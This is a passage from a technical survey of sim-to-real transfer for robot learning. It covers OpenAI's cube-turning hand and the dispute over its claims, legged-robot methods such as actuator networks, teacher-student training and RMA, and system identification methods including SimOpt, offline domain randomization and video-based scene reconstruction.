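The researchers also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether a property of the simulator was above or below average. At the start of a trial, its predictions were close to chance. For the size of the cube, accuracy rose to more than 80% within seconds, although the policy had not been explicitly trained to store it. The mass of the Rubik's Cube remained barely predictable, at 50% to 60%, perhaps because it matters less for turning faces. Policies trained on wider ranges held more information in memory. After 4.8 seconds, the network could predict the size of the block with 68% accuracy from the memory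 of an early ADR policy and 83% from that of a later one.

Such a reading shows that the information is present, but not that the policy acts on it. The erasure experiment is better evidence that it does, because performance fell when only the memory had changed. Both experiments took place in simulation. Evidence from the real hand is indirect. The hand tended to drop the cube early in a trial, before the policy could have learned much about the cube, or after being stuck on one turn for a while, when the policy might have forgotten how the cube moves. Designers can also train a network to estimate the physics explicitly, as the section on legged robots describes.

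### The dispute over the word "solve"

Gary Marcus, a critic of deep learning who then headed the company Robust AI, called OpenAI's announcement misleading. He found the work itself impressive but thought the title should have been about manipulating a cube. His first complaint was that readers would think the network had learned to solve the puzzle, when a conventional program had chosen every turn.

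OpenAI had named Kociemba's algorithm in the announcement and explained in a footnote that the project was about perception and dexterity. Last Week in AI's *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* made the same point in the company's defense. The objection to the headline is fair, but it doesn't weaken the transfer result, because software could long find the turns and the difficult part was making them with a robot hand.

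The complaint about sensors matters more, because the sensors did part of the perception that the project was supposed to demonstrate. Design News' *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* reports an exchange between Marcus and Wojciech Zaremba, who led OpenAI's robotics team. Marcus wrote that the success rate on full scrambles was zero without sensors in the cube. Zaremba answered, "Not true Gary." He had already conceded that results without sensors were weaker, but he blamed the vision system and expected it to improve. The published trials support Marcus. None of the ten camera-only attempts finished the full scramble, and the best got through 31 of 43 steps. Zaremba may have had other attempts in mind, but the paper doesn't report any.

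OpenAI's announcement gave a general success rate of 60% and a rate of 20% for a scramble described as "maximally difficult." Both figures come from the cube with sensors, which the announcement lists among its prototypes but does not link to the figures. The 60% rate also applies only to scrambles that take 15 turns to undo. "Maximally difficult" slightly overstates the other test. Only about three arrangements of a Rubik's Cube need 26 quarter turns, so the randomly scrambled cube almost certainly had a shorter solution than the sequence the hand performed. Three of the ten trials got past 24 steps, so the best estimate of the success rate for a solution of between 25 and 42 steps is 30%.

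The argument became heated. The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed* quotes Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, as saddened by "bad faith criticism." The company also pointed out that a dropped cube counted as a failure even though someone could have put it back and let the hand continue. However, a robot that needs a person to retrieve what it drops loses much of the advantage of working alone.

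### Later hands

OpenAI's policies each handled one known object, on an upturned palm, inside a cage of cameras. *Visual Dexterity* (Chen, Tippur and colleagues, 2022) removed most of these restrictions. Its policy also learned in simulation, but it used a single ordinary depth camera and turned objects whose shapes it had not met in training. It could do this even with the hand facing down, where the object falls if the grip is weak. The median time to reach a new orientation was close to seven seconds. OpenAI's best block policy took about five seconds per target, but with a simple shape, a palm underneath and far better tracking.

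Turning an object in the hand was still a research problem in 2025, when *From Simple to Complex Skills* used it as its test case. The paper cites a 2023 system that manipulates objects by touch alone. OpenAI's team had left out touch because it was too hard to simulate.

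## Legged robots that infer their own dynamics

In OpenAI's robot hand, any inference about the physics happened inside the network's memory. Researchers working on four-legged robots made this inference a separate task. One network learns to walk with the true friction, load and terrain among its inputs, and a second network learns to estimate that information from the robot's recent movements. Earlier, two projects had found that simulated gaits failed on real robots mostly because of the motors.

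### Simulating the motors

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used the Bullet physics engine to train Ghost Robotics' Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to run. With the engine's default settings, training produced only a slow walk, and the real robot fell immediately.

Bullet's default motor computes the torque that will bring the joint to its target by the end of each time step, so a simulated joint stays stable even at very high gains. A real motor controller reacts to the angle it has just measured and may oscillate at the same gains. Real motors also produce less additional torque per unit of current as the current rises. Bullet also had no delay. The team measured the real delay by sending a motor one short pulse and timing how long the sensors took to report movement. The delay was 3 milliseconds for the robot's microcontroller and typically 15 to 19 milliseconds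 for the computer that ran the policy.

Training with a better motor model and the measured delays produced a gallop that reached 1.34 meters per second in simulation and 1.18 on the robot. It used 35% less power than Ghost Robotics' hand-tuned gallop at about the same speed.

Tan and colleagues then tested whether robustness training could have replaced these corrections. They trained 100 trotting controllers in each of three ways, picked the three from each group with the best simulated scores, and ran each one three times on the robot. Controllers trained in the default simulator did badly, with or without random pushes during training. Only those trained in the corrected simulator performed similarly in simulation and on the robot, and this required both the motor model and the delay.

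Randomization helped further once the simulator was accurate. Randomized controllers had lower average scores across the simulated test conditions, but their scores varied less. Giving the policy less information also helped. A policy that received only the body's tilt and rotation (four numbers) did worse in simulation than one that also received the eight motor angles, but better on the robot. A policy with fewer inputs has fewer details of the simulation to rely on.

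The Minitaur's motors drive its legs directly, which makes them fairly easy to describe with equations. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) worked with ANYmal, a robot the size of a medium dog whose actuators are harder to model. Each of its 12 motors moves its joint through a spring, which protects the robot from impacts and lets it measure torque accurately. An earlier hand-built model of these actuators had nearly a hundred parameters.

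Hwangbo and colleagues replaced the equations with a small neural network, the actuator network:

$$\hat\tau_t = f\big(e_t,\ e_{t-0.01},\ e_{t-0.02},\ \dot q_t,\ \dot q_{t-0.01},\ \dot q_{t-0.02}\big)$$

Here *e* is the difference between a joint's position and its target, $\dot q$ is the joint's speed, and the subscripts are times in seconds. The output is the joint torque. The network needs the two past moments because they give clues to what can't be measured directly inside the actuator, such as the state of its internal controllers. During training, the policy outputs target positions, the actuator network turns them into torques, and an ordinary simulator computes how the rigid parts of the robot move.

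Collecting the data took less than four minutes. A simple controller moved ANYmal's feet up and down at 1 to 25 cycles per second while people disturbed the robot by hand. The 12 identical actuators supplied more than a million samples. When the movements covered too narrow a range of frequencies, the simulated robot oscillated unnaturally. Åström had warned about this kind of problem with uninformative data.

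On held-out data, the network's average error was 0.74 newton-meters, compared with 3.55 for a model that assumes an ideal motor, which delivers any torque instantly. The finished walking policies produced movements unlike those the network had learned from. On these movements, its error was about 30% higher, at 0.97 newton-meters, but still far below the ideal-motor model's 5.74.

The team also trained policies with the ideal motor and with a hand-built motor model tuned for more than a week. The rest of the training was identical, including the randomized masses and joint positions. On the robot, neither policy could take a single step without falling, and the legs shook violently. With the actuator network, ANYmal walked for five minutes without a failure and ran at 1.5 meters per second, up from its previous record of 1.2. Another policy got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen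 positions the team tried. The policies kept working for more than three months without changes, even after the team fitted a new drive with a spring three times as stiff.

An actuator network is specific to one type of actuator, and training it requires torque measurements that many robots can't provide. It also doesn't model the ground, and all of these tests took place on flat floors.

### Teacher and student

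Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, took ANYmal outdoors without cameras. The robot was what roboticists call blind, because its policy had only the joint sensors and an inertial sensor, which measures the body's rotation and acceleration.

After a blind robot's shin hits a step, its joint readings contain evidence of the step, so the policy needs a history of those readings. When the team trained a network with such a history directly by reinforcement learning, it never learned to balance, let alone walk on a slope. The network had to learn to interpret its readings while also learning to walk, with only the reward to learn from.

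Lee and colleagues split the problem into two stages. In the first, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning with privileged information that the simulator can supply: the ground's height at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. The teacher compresses this into a short list of numbers, $\bar l_t$, and uses it to choose an action, $\bar a_t$. In the second stage, a student policy receives the last two seconds of sensor readings instead, and training minimizes

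$$\mathcal{L} = \|\bar a_t - a_t\|^2 + \|\bar l_t - l_t\|^2$$

where $a_t$ and $l_t$ are the student's own action and its own list. The student no longer has to find good actions by trial and error, because at every step the teacher supplies the right one. The student controls the simulated robot while it learns, so its training data include the awkward positions that its own mistakes lead to.

The terrain became harder as training went on. The program kept selecting hills, steps and stairs that the current policy could cross between 50% and 90% of the time, an approach similar to the growing randomization ranges used to train OpenAI's robot hand.

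The robot learned a reflex that nobody had programmed. When a front foot caught on a step 16.8 centimeters high, the robot lifted that foot higher on the next swing. The left foot rose as high as 22.5 centimeters, compared with its usual maximum of 12.9. The team trained another network to reconstruct the terrain from the student's internal numbers, and the estimated height of the ground ahead rose after the collision. In simulated tests, policies with a shorter memory had more trouble with steps, especially when the hind legs reached them, but memory length made little difference on smooth slopes.

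Although training included only rigid ground, the real robot walked through mud, snow, moss, running water and thick vegetation. It averaged 0.45 meters per second on moss and 0.34 on mud, while an earlier controller designed by engineers averaged 0.20 on both. The earlier controller's averages overstate its performance because they exclude its falls. The robot also climbed steps of up to 13.4 centimeters while carrying 10 kilograms, a load the team had never simulated.

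The same controller ran on two ANYmal robots in the urban round of the Subterranean Challenge, a competition held by DARPA, the American defense research agency, in which robots searched underground spaces. The robots completed four 60-minute missions without the walking controller failing. This is better evidence than a team's own outdoor tests because the rules barred operators from physically helping a robot.

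### Rapid Motor Adaptation

In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) used a separate module to estimate the surroundings and gave its output to the policy as an input. Their robot was the A1, a fairly cheap 12-kilogram machine from the Chinese company Unitree. They did not calibrate the simulator to it or train an actuator network. The A1's motors don't work through springs as ANYmal's do, which probably made that easier, and the robot walked slowly because the reward stopped increasing above 0.35 meters per second.

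Training has two phases. In the first, the simulator supplies a list of 17 true properties, $e_t$: the mass of the load and its position (3 numbers), the strength of each motor (12), the friction, and the height of the ground under the feet. An encoder network μ compresses them into a vector of eight numbers, $z_t$, and the policy π acts on that vector:

$$z_t=\mu(e_t),\qquad a_t=\pi(x_t,\ a_{t-1},\ z_t)$$

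The state $x_t$ consists of 30 sensor readings, such as joint angles and foot contacts, and the action $a_t$ is a target angle for each of the 12 joints. Reinforcement learning trains μ and π together, so $z_t$ comes to hold the information about the 17 properties that is useful for walking. Training took 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about a day on a desktop computer.

The real robot has no access to $e_t$. In the second phase, therefore, an adaptation module φ learns to estimate the vector from the last 50 states and actions, which cover half a second:

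$$\hat z_t=\phi(x_{t-50},\dots,x_{t-1},\ a_{t-50},\dots,a_{t-1}),\qquad \text{loss}=\|\hat z_t-z_t\|^2$$

A legged robot can infer its own dynamics because the same command moves a joint differently on ice, on carpet or under a heavy load. While the module is being trained, the policy walks using the module's own estimates of $z_t$, which are random at first, so the robot often stumbles. The simulator still supplies the correct $z_t$ for every stumble. If the module learned only from smooth walking, it would get no practice with the situations in which the robot needs it most.

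On the robot, both networks' weights stay fixed. The policy runs 100 times per second and always uses the latest estimate from the slower module, which runs 10 times per second.

Kumar and colleagues trained the module to estimate the encoder's vector rather than the 17 properties themselves. Several combinations of those properties can produce the same movement. For example, a robot that speeds up too slowly may have a heavy load or weak motors, and the joint readings may not distinguish the two. If one correction works for both cases, the encoder can give them similar vectors, and RMA doesn't have to tell them apart.

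The simulated tests support this choice. The properties varied over slightly wider ranges than in training, and changed about once per second:

| Policy | Success in simulation |
|---|---|
| Receives the true *z* | 76.2% |
| RMA, estimates *z* | 73.5% |
| Ordinary domain randomization, no *z* | 62.4% |
| Estimates the properties themselves | 56.5% |
| RMA with the adaptation module off | 52.1% |
| Adjusts *z* by trial and error | 41.7% |

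The last method needed 40,000 steps to adjust, almost seven minutes of walking, by which time the conditions had changed hundreds of times.

### A step onto oil

To watch the module work, the team poured oil on a plastic sheet, wrapped the A1's feet in plastic and recorded the robot crossing the sheet. About two seconds in, the feet start to slide. The joints then respond to commands differently than they would on firm ground, and the module's half-second history starts to include these readings. Within a tenth of a second, the module computes a new estimate from a history recorded mostly on firm ground, with a little sliding at the end. Half a second after the first slip, the robot has moved about 17 centimeters at 0.35 meters per second, and the whole history comes from the slippery patch.

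Kumar and colleagues plotted two of the eight numbers in $\hat z$, and both changed when the slipping began. Given the new values, the policy output different joint targets. The knee torque settled at a somewhat higher level, and the legs returned to roughly their old rhythm. The two numbers did not return to their earlier values, because the ground was still slippery. Neither number has an assigned meaning, so they can't be interpreted as a friction coefficient. The robot crossed the oil in 90% of runs. When the team threw a 5-kilogram bag onto the robot's back in mid-stride, its body dipped, two other numbers in the vector jumped, and the robot recovered.

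Unlike the adaptive controllers that Rohrs and colleagues made unstable, RMA computes each estimate afresh from the last half second of data, so errors can't accumulate. But each estimate influences the robot's next movements, and those movements produce the next estimate. Kumar and colleagues do not prove that this loop is stable.

### What the robot trials compared

On hardware, the team compared RMA with the controller that Unitree ships with the A1 and with RMA's own policy with the adaptation module off. Each method had five trials per test, or two if it failed badly. RMA crossed uneven foam and a memory-foam mattress every time, and stepped down 15 centimeters in 80% of trials. It carried up to 12 kilograms, the robot's own weight, with a high success rate. With the module off, the robot rarely fell but stopped moving forward when the load exceeded 8 kilograms. With Unitree's controller,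 the robot carried more than the 5 kilograms Unitree advertises but began to sag at about 8, and it failed on the uneven foam.

Five successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. The choice of baselines is a bigger problem. A policy that learned to walk with a good *z* is bound to do worse without one, so these trials show that RMA needs its estimator, but not that estimating the conditions beats ordinary randomization. Testing that requires a baseline policy that never had a *z*, and the team ran that comparison only in simulation, to avoid damaging the robot. There, ordinary randomization trailed RMA by 11 percentage points but beat RMA without its estimator by 10.

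Outdoors, the A1 walked on sand, mud and tall grass without failing in any trial. It succeeded in 70% of trials on the stairs of a hiking trail and 80% on piles of cement and pebbles. Its training had included no stairs, soft ground or plants.

### A hike with an unreliable map

A blind robot has to touch an obstacle before it can react, which keeps it slow. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave ANYmal a map of the ground's height, which it builds from depth cameras or a laser scanner as it walks. Such maps are often wrong. Tall grass looks like a wall, snow looks like solid ground, and shiny floors look like trenches. When the feet slip, the robot also misjudges its own position, which shifts the map.

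The student therefore had to learn when to trust the map. In 60% of training episodes the simulated map had ordinary errors, in 30% it was badly displaced, and in 10% it was mostly noise. The student combines the map with its sense of its own body through a gate:

$$b_t = g(b'_t) + \alpha_t \odot l^{\text{map}}_t$$

Here $b'_t$ is a first estimate from the history of all readings, and $l^{\text{map}}_t$ contains features of the map. The network computes the gate $\alpha_t$ from $b'_t$ and uses it to scale each feature by a value between 0 and 1. If the feet keep landing below the height shown on the map, the network can set the gate near 0, so that the robot walks as if it had no map.

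In one test, ANYmal stepped onto a foam block that looked solid. A network decoded the assumed ground level from the student's internal estimate. This level dropped as the foot sank in and stayed low after the foot left the block. On a slippery platform, the decoded friction fell and the robot took faster steps. With its sensors covered, the robot bumped into the first stair and then climbed the rest.

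The team took ANYmal up the Etzel, a mountain in Switzerland, on a 2.2-kilometer loop with 120 meters of climbing. The robot reached the top in 31 minutes, compared with the 35 minutes listed for hikers on the signpost, and finished the loop in 78 minutes, compared with a hiking planner's estimate of 76. It did not fall, and people helped only by reattaching a loose shoe and changing batteries. In controlled tests it reliably climbed steps of up to 30.5 centimeters, while the blind controller of Lee and colleagues began to fail at 20 centimeters. Four ANYmals using the new controller also covered more than 1,700 meters without a fall in the final of the Subterranean Challenge, which their team won.

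Height maps can't represent a perfectly vertical surface, so the front of each simulated stair leaned slightly. An early policy learned to use this slope and transferred poorly. Transfer improved after the team built the simulated stairs out of boxes.

### Humanoids

Humanoids are harder to balance because they stand on two feet, but by 2026 policies trained in simulation could walk them over rough ground. In *SSR* (2026), an AgiBot X2 humanoid walked 1.3 kilometers through an industrial park in 40 minutes, over stairs, platforms and grassy slopes, without a misstep or a reset. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 with a depth camera succeeded in 37 of 40 trials on stepping stones, stairs, gaps and balance beams, with no tuning on the robot. That team did not test it on unstructured outdoor ground. The humanoid in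 *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) climbed and descended six real staircases of different shapes and ran at 2 meters per second.

All of these figures come from the teams that built the policies. The ANYmal results appeared in *Science Robotics*, a peer-reviewed journal, and the competition gave them an outside check. The humanoid results are recent preprints, and none comes from an outside tester. Some are demonstrations more than measurements. *Booster Lab* (2026), for example, uses a set of snapshots to document the Booster T1 walking and running over gravel, grass and speed bumps. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) reports a four-legged robot reaching 6 meters per second, but this was an instantaneous peak as the robot dropped from an obstacle.

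### What the estimator can't recognize

Kumar and colleagues write that training should cover whatever the robot will encounter. Their own robot then walked through mud, which training did not cover. A derivation by Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, helps to explain how both can be true. They write the simulator's equation of motion with the nominal values on the left, and collect everything that randomization changes in one term on the right:

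$$\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G+\bar\tau_{\text{contact}}=\tau_{\text{input}}+\tau_{\text{DR}}(s;p)$$

The terms on the left are the torques due to inertia, to the robot's own motion, to gravity and to contact with the ground. On the right are the motor torque and an extra torque, $\tau_{\text{DR}}$, which depends on the state *s* and the randomized parameters *p*. If every part of the robot is 10% heavier than the model assumes, for example, the extra torque is

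$$\tau_{\text{DR}} = -0.1\,(\bar M\ddot q+\bar C+\bar G)$$

So randomizing parameters has the same effect as running the nominal simulator with a family of extra torques at the joints. An estimator that relies on joint readings responds to those torques, whatever causes them. Mud dragging on a foot may affect the joints much as some mixture of weak motors, uneven ground and low friction would. The A1's training included all three, so a response learned for that mixture may also work in mud. This explanation is plausible, but Kumar and colleagues did not publish an analysis of what their module estimated on mud.

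The oily sheet was an easier test than the heavy loads because its friction was probably within the training range of 0.05 to 4.5 (rubber on concrete is about 1). The robot carried 12 kilograms although training loads only went up to 6, so the estimator can evidently work somewhat beyond the range it learned. Recent humanoid results look similar. In *Watch Your Step* (2026), a policy succeeded in 84.6% of runs on the kinds of terrain it had trained on and 83.1% on other kinds, although falls rose from 3.3% to 5.2%. A physical G1 with this policy also crossed a gap and a drop outside its training distribution.

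An effect that produces torques unlike any in the family is more dangerous. Cha and colleagues list several that ordinary simulators can't produce, including friction that changes with speed in a complicated way and motors whose torque depends on their exact angle. RMA's adaptation module returns eight numbers even for these effects, with no indication of how reliable they are. The failures of the Minitaur and ANYmal with badly simulated motors show how bad the mismatch can get, although neither robot had an estimator like RMA's.

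Cha and colleagues widen the range of simulated dynamics by adding torques from randomly weighted neural networks, much as OpenAI's team did with the robot hand. They report better robustness than with ordinary randomization on TOCABI, a 180-centimeter, 100-kilogram humanoid. The added torque is bounded and depends on little more than the current state, which limits the dynamics it can simulate.

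Some failures come from evidence that arrives too late. The A1 sometimes fell when it dropped suddenly on a staircase or when rocks blocked several legs at once, because it was already falling before its half-second of history could help. Lee and colleagues say that their blind robot will walk off a cliff if told to. Miki and colleagues' robot may do the same even with its map, because the map is blank behind an edge and the policy acts as if the ground continues.

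Miki and colleagues suggest that a future policy could test the ground with a foot, as a careful animal would. Teacher–student training makes this hard to learn because the teacher always receives the exact terrain and gains nothing by probing. A student that copies the teacher therefore gets no examples of probing.

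## Fitting the simulator to the real robot

RMA estimates the physics while the robot walks. In system identification, engineers instead estimate it from measurements of the real robot and correct the simulator before training a policy. They usually keep the simulator's equations and change only the parameters, whereas ANYmal's actuator network replaced the motor equations altogether.

### A good fit with the wrong numbers

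Suppose a robot drags a block across a table at a steady speed and measures a force of 3.9 newtons. The force is *F* = *μmg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient, *m* the mass and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. A 1-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4 fits this measurement, and so does a 2-kilogram block with a coefficient of 0.2. Dragging the block for longer won't show which is correct, because the force depends only on the product of *μ* and *m*.

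Now suppose the robot shoves the block and releases it at 1 meter per second. The block slides a distance of *v*²/(2*μg*), which is 13 centimeters for the first pair of numbers and 26 for the second. An engineer who chose the wrong pair has a simulator that matches every recording but gets this sliding distance wrong by a factor of two.

To tell the pairs apart, the robot has to measure the force while the block speeds up. The force is then *μmg* + *ma*, so accelerating at 2 meters per second squared takes 5.9 newtons for the light block and 7.9 for the heavy one. But if the policy will only drag the block slowly, either pair is good enough.

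For a robot arm, each rigid link has ten such numbers: its mass, three for its center of mass and six for its rotational inertia. The joint torques are linear in all of them:

$$\tau = Y(q,\dot q,\ddot q)\,\pi$$

Here *π* is the list of numbers, and the engineer computes the matrix *Y* from the measured joint angles, speeds and accelerations. Ordinary least squares then finds the best fit. But some changes to *π* have no effect on the torques, as Wensing, Niemeyer and Slotine (2017) explain in *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification*. Removing an infinitely thin rod along the axis of a rotating joint from one link and adding it to the next, for example, would not change how the robot moves. This ambiguity is harmless because it can't affect any policy.

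An ambiguity between parameters is harmful when it appears in the recordings but not in the robot's later motions. Wensing and colleagues warn about experiments that restrict a robot's motion, which engineers have often used to identify the inertial parameters of legged robots' limbs. If a link can only turn about a fixed vertical axis, for example, the torque depends on just one of its ten inertial parameters. That parameter isn't the mass, so the recordings can't be used to determine the mass, which affects the forces once the robot walks.

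Friction and contact are harder to identify. For an object sliding on a surface, *Dynamic Model of Planar Sliding* (2018) derives formulas that determine only products and ratios of the friction parameters. Some collisions contain too little information to estimate the friction coefficient, according to *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models* (2017). For example, if the surfaces stick on impact, every coefficient above a certain threshold predicts the same outcome. That paper's fitted values also varied widely between trials. The more accurate models of joint friction are nonlinear in their parameters, which makes them considerably harder to fit, as *Probabilistic Latent Variable Modeling for Dynamic Friction Identification and Estimation* (2024) notes.

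### SimOpt

Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, fitted a distribution of simulator parameters instead of a single value for each. Their method, SimOpt, starts from a Gaussian distribution over the parameters ξ and repeats one cycle. First, reinforcement learning trains a policy on simulators drawn from the current distribution. The real robot then runs this policy three times while a depth camera tracks the object. The same policy also runs in 9,600 simulators drawn from the distribution, and the program measures how far each simulated run is from the real ones. Finally, it moves the distribution toward the parameters that came closest:

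$$\min_{\phi_{i+1}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_{\phi_{i+1}}}\big[D(\tau_\xi,\tau_{\text{real}})\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{KL}\big(p_{\phi_{i+1}}\,\|\,p_{\phi_i}\big)\le\epsilon$$

Here φ is the mean and covariance of the Gaussian, and *i* counts the cycles. *D* adds up the differences in joint angles and object positions between two runs. The constraint keeps each step small by limiting the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. Without it, the distribution could jump to simulators the current policy never trained on, where the policy's behavior would be a poor guide for fitting the simulator.

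The offline replay test from the first section repeats the recorded actions in the simulator, whereas SimOpt lets the policy react to each simulated situation. In a simulated test, SimOpt produced useful updates even without comparing the cabinet's position, apparently because the arm's movements depended on it.

In one real task, a Franka Panda arm had to pull open a drawer. At first, one finger pushed the handle from below so hard that the gripper began to open. After one update, based on three real runs, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 test trials. In the other task, an ABB Yumi robot had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole tilted at 45 degrees. It missed at first and came close after one update. After two updates, based on six real runs, it succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. With so few trials, the true success rates could be as low as 83% for the drawer and 68% for the peg. Training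 the policy on a cluster of 64 graphics processors took about 22 minutes per cycle for the drawer and 7 for the peg.

On the robots, Chebotar and colleagues compared these policies only with the ones from before the updates, so the results show that fitting helped, but not that fitting a distribution works better than fitting a single value.

They compared SimOpt with wide randomization in simulation. When the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 centimeters, the policy learned to open the drawer. At 10 centimeters, it reached for the handle but didn't open the drawer. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and shifted it to match a cabinet 15 centimeters away in three cycles, or 22 centimeters away in five. The wide-range policies were small networks trained for only 200 iterations, so they might have succeeded with longer training. But more training can't help when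 the task is impossible, as in the peg task, where wide ranges produced pegs too large for the hole and ropes too short to reach it.

### Why keep a distribution

In the peg task, the fitted distribution partly linked the compliance of the robot's joints (how much they give under load) to their damping. The team explains that extra damping can compensate if the fit makes a joint too compliant. The block's mass and friction were ambiguous in the same way. With a single estimate, the policy would train on one combination, which may be wrong, whereas a distribution lets it train on many that fit. The covariance matters because separate ranges for mass and friction would also include a 2-kilogram block with a friction coefficient of 0.4, which the measurement rules out.

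Not every fitted number is informative. The rope's density started at 2,500 and ended at 2,500.12, but this is weak evidence for the first guess because the starting distribution had a standard deviation of only about 0.1% of that value, so SimOpt hardly tried any others. The drawer handle's friction parameter moved by three of its starting standard deviations. SimOpt doesn't check whether such a value is physically right, so the new value may partly compensate for something the simulator lacks.

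### Fitting from old recordings

SimOpt needs the physical robot in every cycle, and the robot has to run policies that may still be bad. Offline domain randomization fits the distribution once, from existing recordings, before any policy training. Each recorded transition consists of a state *s*, an action *a* and the next state *s*′. The method looks for the distribution that makes these transitions most likely:

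$$\max_\phi\ \sum_{(s,a,s')}\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p_\phi}\big[P_\xi(s'\mid s,a)\big]$$

$P_\xi$ is the probability that a simulator with parameters ξ assigns to what the robot did next. The DROPO algorithm uses this probability to fit a Gaussian. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell, 2025) reports that DROPO transferred better on standard benchmarks than both uniform ranges and DROID, an earlier method that matches a single human demonstration.

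Fickinger and colleagues proved that with more and more data, the fitted distribution converges to the true parameters with zero spread. The proof assumes that:

- the real system is one of the simulators in the family, and the recordings contain its full state;
- the transitions are independent samples from one fixed distribution;
- the simulator's probabilities are bounded and change continuously with ξ;
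- the mean and covariance lie within known bounds;
- every recorded transition has at least some fixed, positive probability under every candidate distribution;
- only the true parameters, with zero spread, reproduce the behavior in the data.

The estimate converges in probability, meaning that large errors become ever less likely. With an additional smoothness condition, it converges with probability one. Convergence in probability can also hold under weaker assumptions. The recordings may come from a statistically steady process instead of being independent, and the minimum-probability requirement, which ordinary Gaussian noise would violate, can be replaced by a milder condition.

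The first assumption is never strictly true of a physical robot. If the real system lies outside the family, the method still finds the parameters that best fit the recordings, but those may not be the best parameters for training a policy. Modeling an effect missing from the equations requires a different approach, such as the residual models in the next section.

Recordings of steady dragging violate the last assumption, since many pairs of mass and friction fit them equally well. Fickinger and colleagues show that the estimate then approaches the set of equally good parameter values but may end up anywhere in that set. A fitted distribution can therefore be narrow and still be wrong. For the dragged block, it could settle on a mass of 2 kilograms and a friction coefficient of 0.2 with no spread, although the true values are 1 kilogram and 0.4.

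The spread can vanish because the formula averages over ξ separately for each transition, so a wide distribution helps only when different parameters fit different transitions best. That may happen when the simulator omits a real effect. With a perfect simulator and plenty of data, one set of parameters fits all the transitions, and the method reduces to ordinary system identification.

### Building the scene from a video

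Real-to-sim methods also automate scene building. A common tool is Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of small, soft-edged colored blobs. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the frames of a video, and can then render the scene from new viewpoints. The blobs don't model forces or collisions, so the simulator needs a second model for those. In *D-REX* (2026), a system for learning to grasp, the scan supplies an object's shape and its position relative to the robot, and system identification starts from that information.

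In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) scanned a robot's workspace with a phone and corrected the colors to match the robot's own cameras. They modeled a plush toy and a rope as point masses connected by springs. To find the stiffness of each spring, they filmed a person handling the object and adjusted the model until it moved as the object did in the video.

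They used the simulator to test policies that had trained only on real demonstrations. Several versions of each policy, saved at different stages of training, ran both in the simulator and on a real arm. The table gives the correlation between simulated and real success rates, the same coefficient that Kadian and colleagues used for Habitat:

| Simulator | Packing a toy | Threading a rope through a clip | Pushing a T-shaped block |
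|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
| Cruder physics | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| No color correction | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | not feasible | 0.237 | 0.649 |

"Cruder physics" means one stiffness for all the springs or, for the rigid block, altered friction. The altered friction barely lowered the correlation, while the wrong colors lowered it a lot. Each real success rate comes from only 16 to 27 trials, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 10 to 12 percentage points. Including early, weak versions of the policies also makes a high correlation easier to reach than comparing only good ones would.

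*SimFoundry* (Ranawaka, Wong et al., 2026) automates nearly the whole process. It takes one video of a tabletop, finds the objects, generates a 3D shape for each, adds joints to drawers and cabinets, and places everything in a simulator. This takes about five minutes per object. A vision-language model, which is a network trained on images and text, in effect guesses each object's mass and friction from its appearance.

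Simulated and real success rates had an average correlation of 0.911 across seven tasks. Three of those tasks had only three policies to compare, and three pairs of random numbers correlate above 0.9 about one time in seven. PolaRiS, an earlier system, scored more than 0.59 lower. It does better when policies first train briefly on its simulated images, a step the comparison left out.

A policy trained from scratch on SimFoundry's simulations put a pot on a stove in 99% of trials on a real two-armed robot. For a single-armed robot, Ranawaka and colleagues took a version of π0.5 already trained on real robot data and fine-tuned it on simulated demonstrations. It succeeded every time at stacking dishes. π0.5 succeeded 60% of the time at putting away a marker, and adding some real demonstrations of that task raised this to 92%. Because a scan gives only a single estimate of a scene, they also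 generated "digital cousins," variants with differently shaped objects or other layouts. Training with varied objects raised success with unfamiliar real pots by 50 percentage points.

### What a camera can't measure

These results suggest that guessed masses are good enough for many tabletop tasks. An arm that moves to commanded positions will follow nearly the same path whether the cup it is holding weighs 200 or 300 grams. The guess matters more when an object is close to the limit of the robot's strength or grip, or when it has to slide or swing. A photograph doesn't show whether a sealed carton is full or how hard a closed drawer is to pull.

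An object's weight can't be determined from a video of someone handling it. If the hand's path is given and its force is not measured, doubling every mass and stiffness in a spring model leaves the motion unchanged. The robot could measure the weight by lifting the object, but it would still have to push or slide the object to measure friction.

The most ambitious claims come from World Labs, which in July 2026 acquired SceniX, several of whose researchers had worked on the phone-scan study. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) claims that policies trained with "zero real-world training data" ran for an hour without human intervention on each of five tasks, including plugging in cables and moving test tubes. It doesn't report how many attempts the robots made in an hour, or how many runs it took to get an uninterrupted one. "Zero" applies only to the policy's training, because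 the system builds its simulations from recordings of the real robot, its objects and demonstrations of the task.

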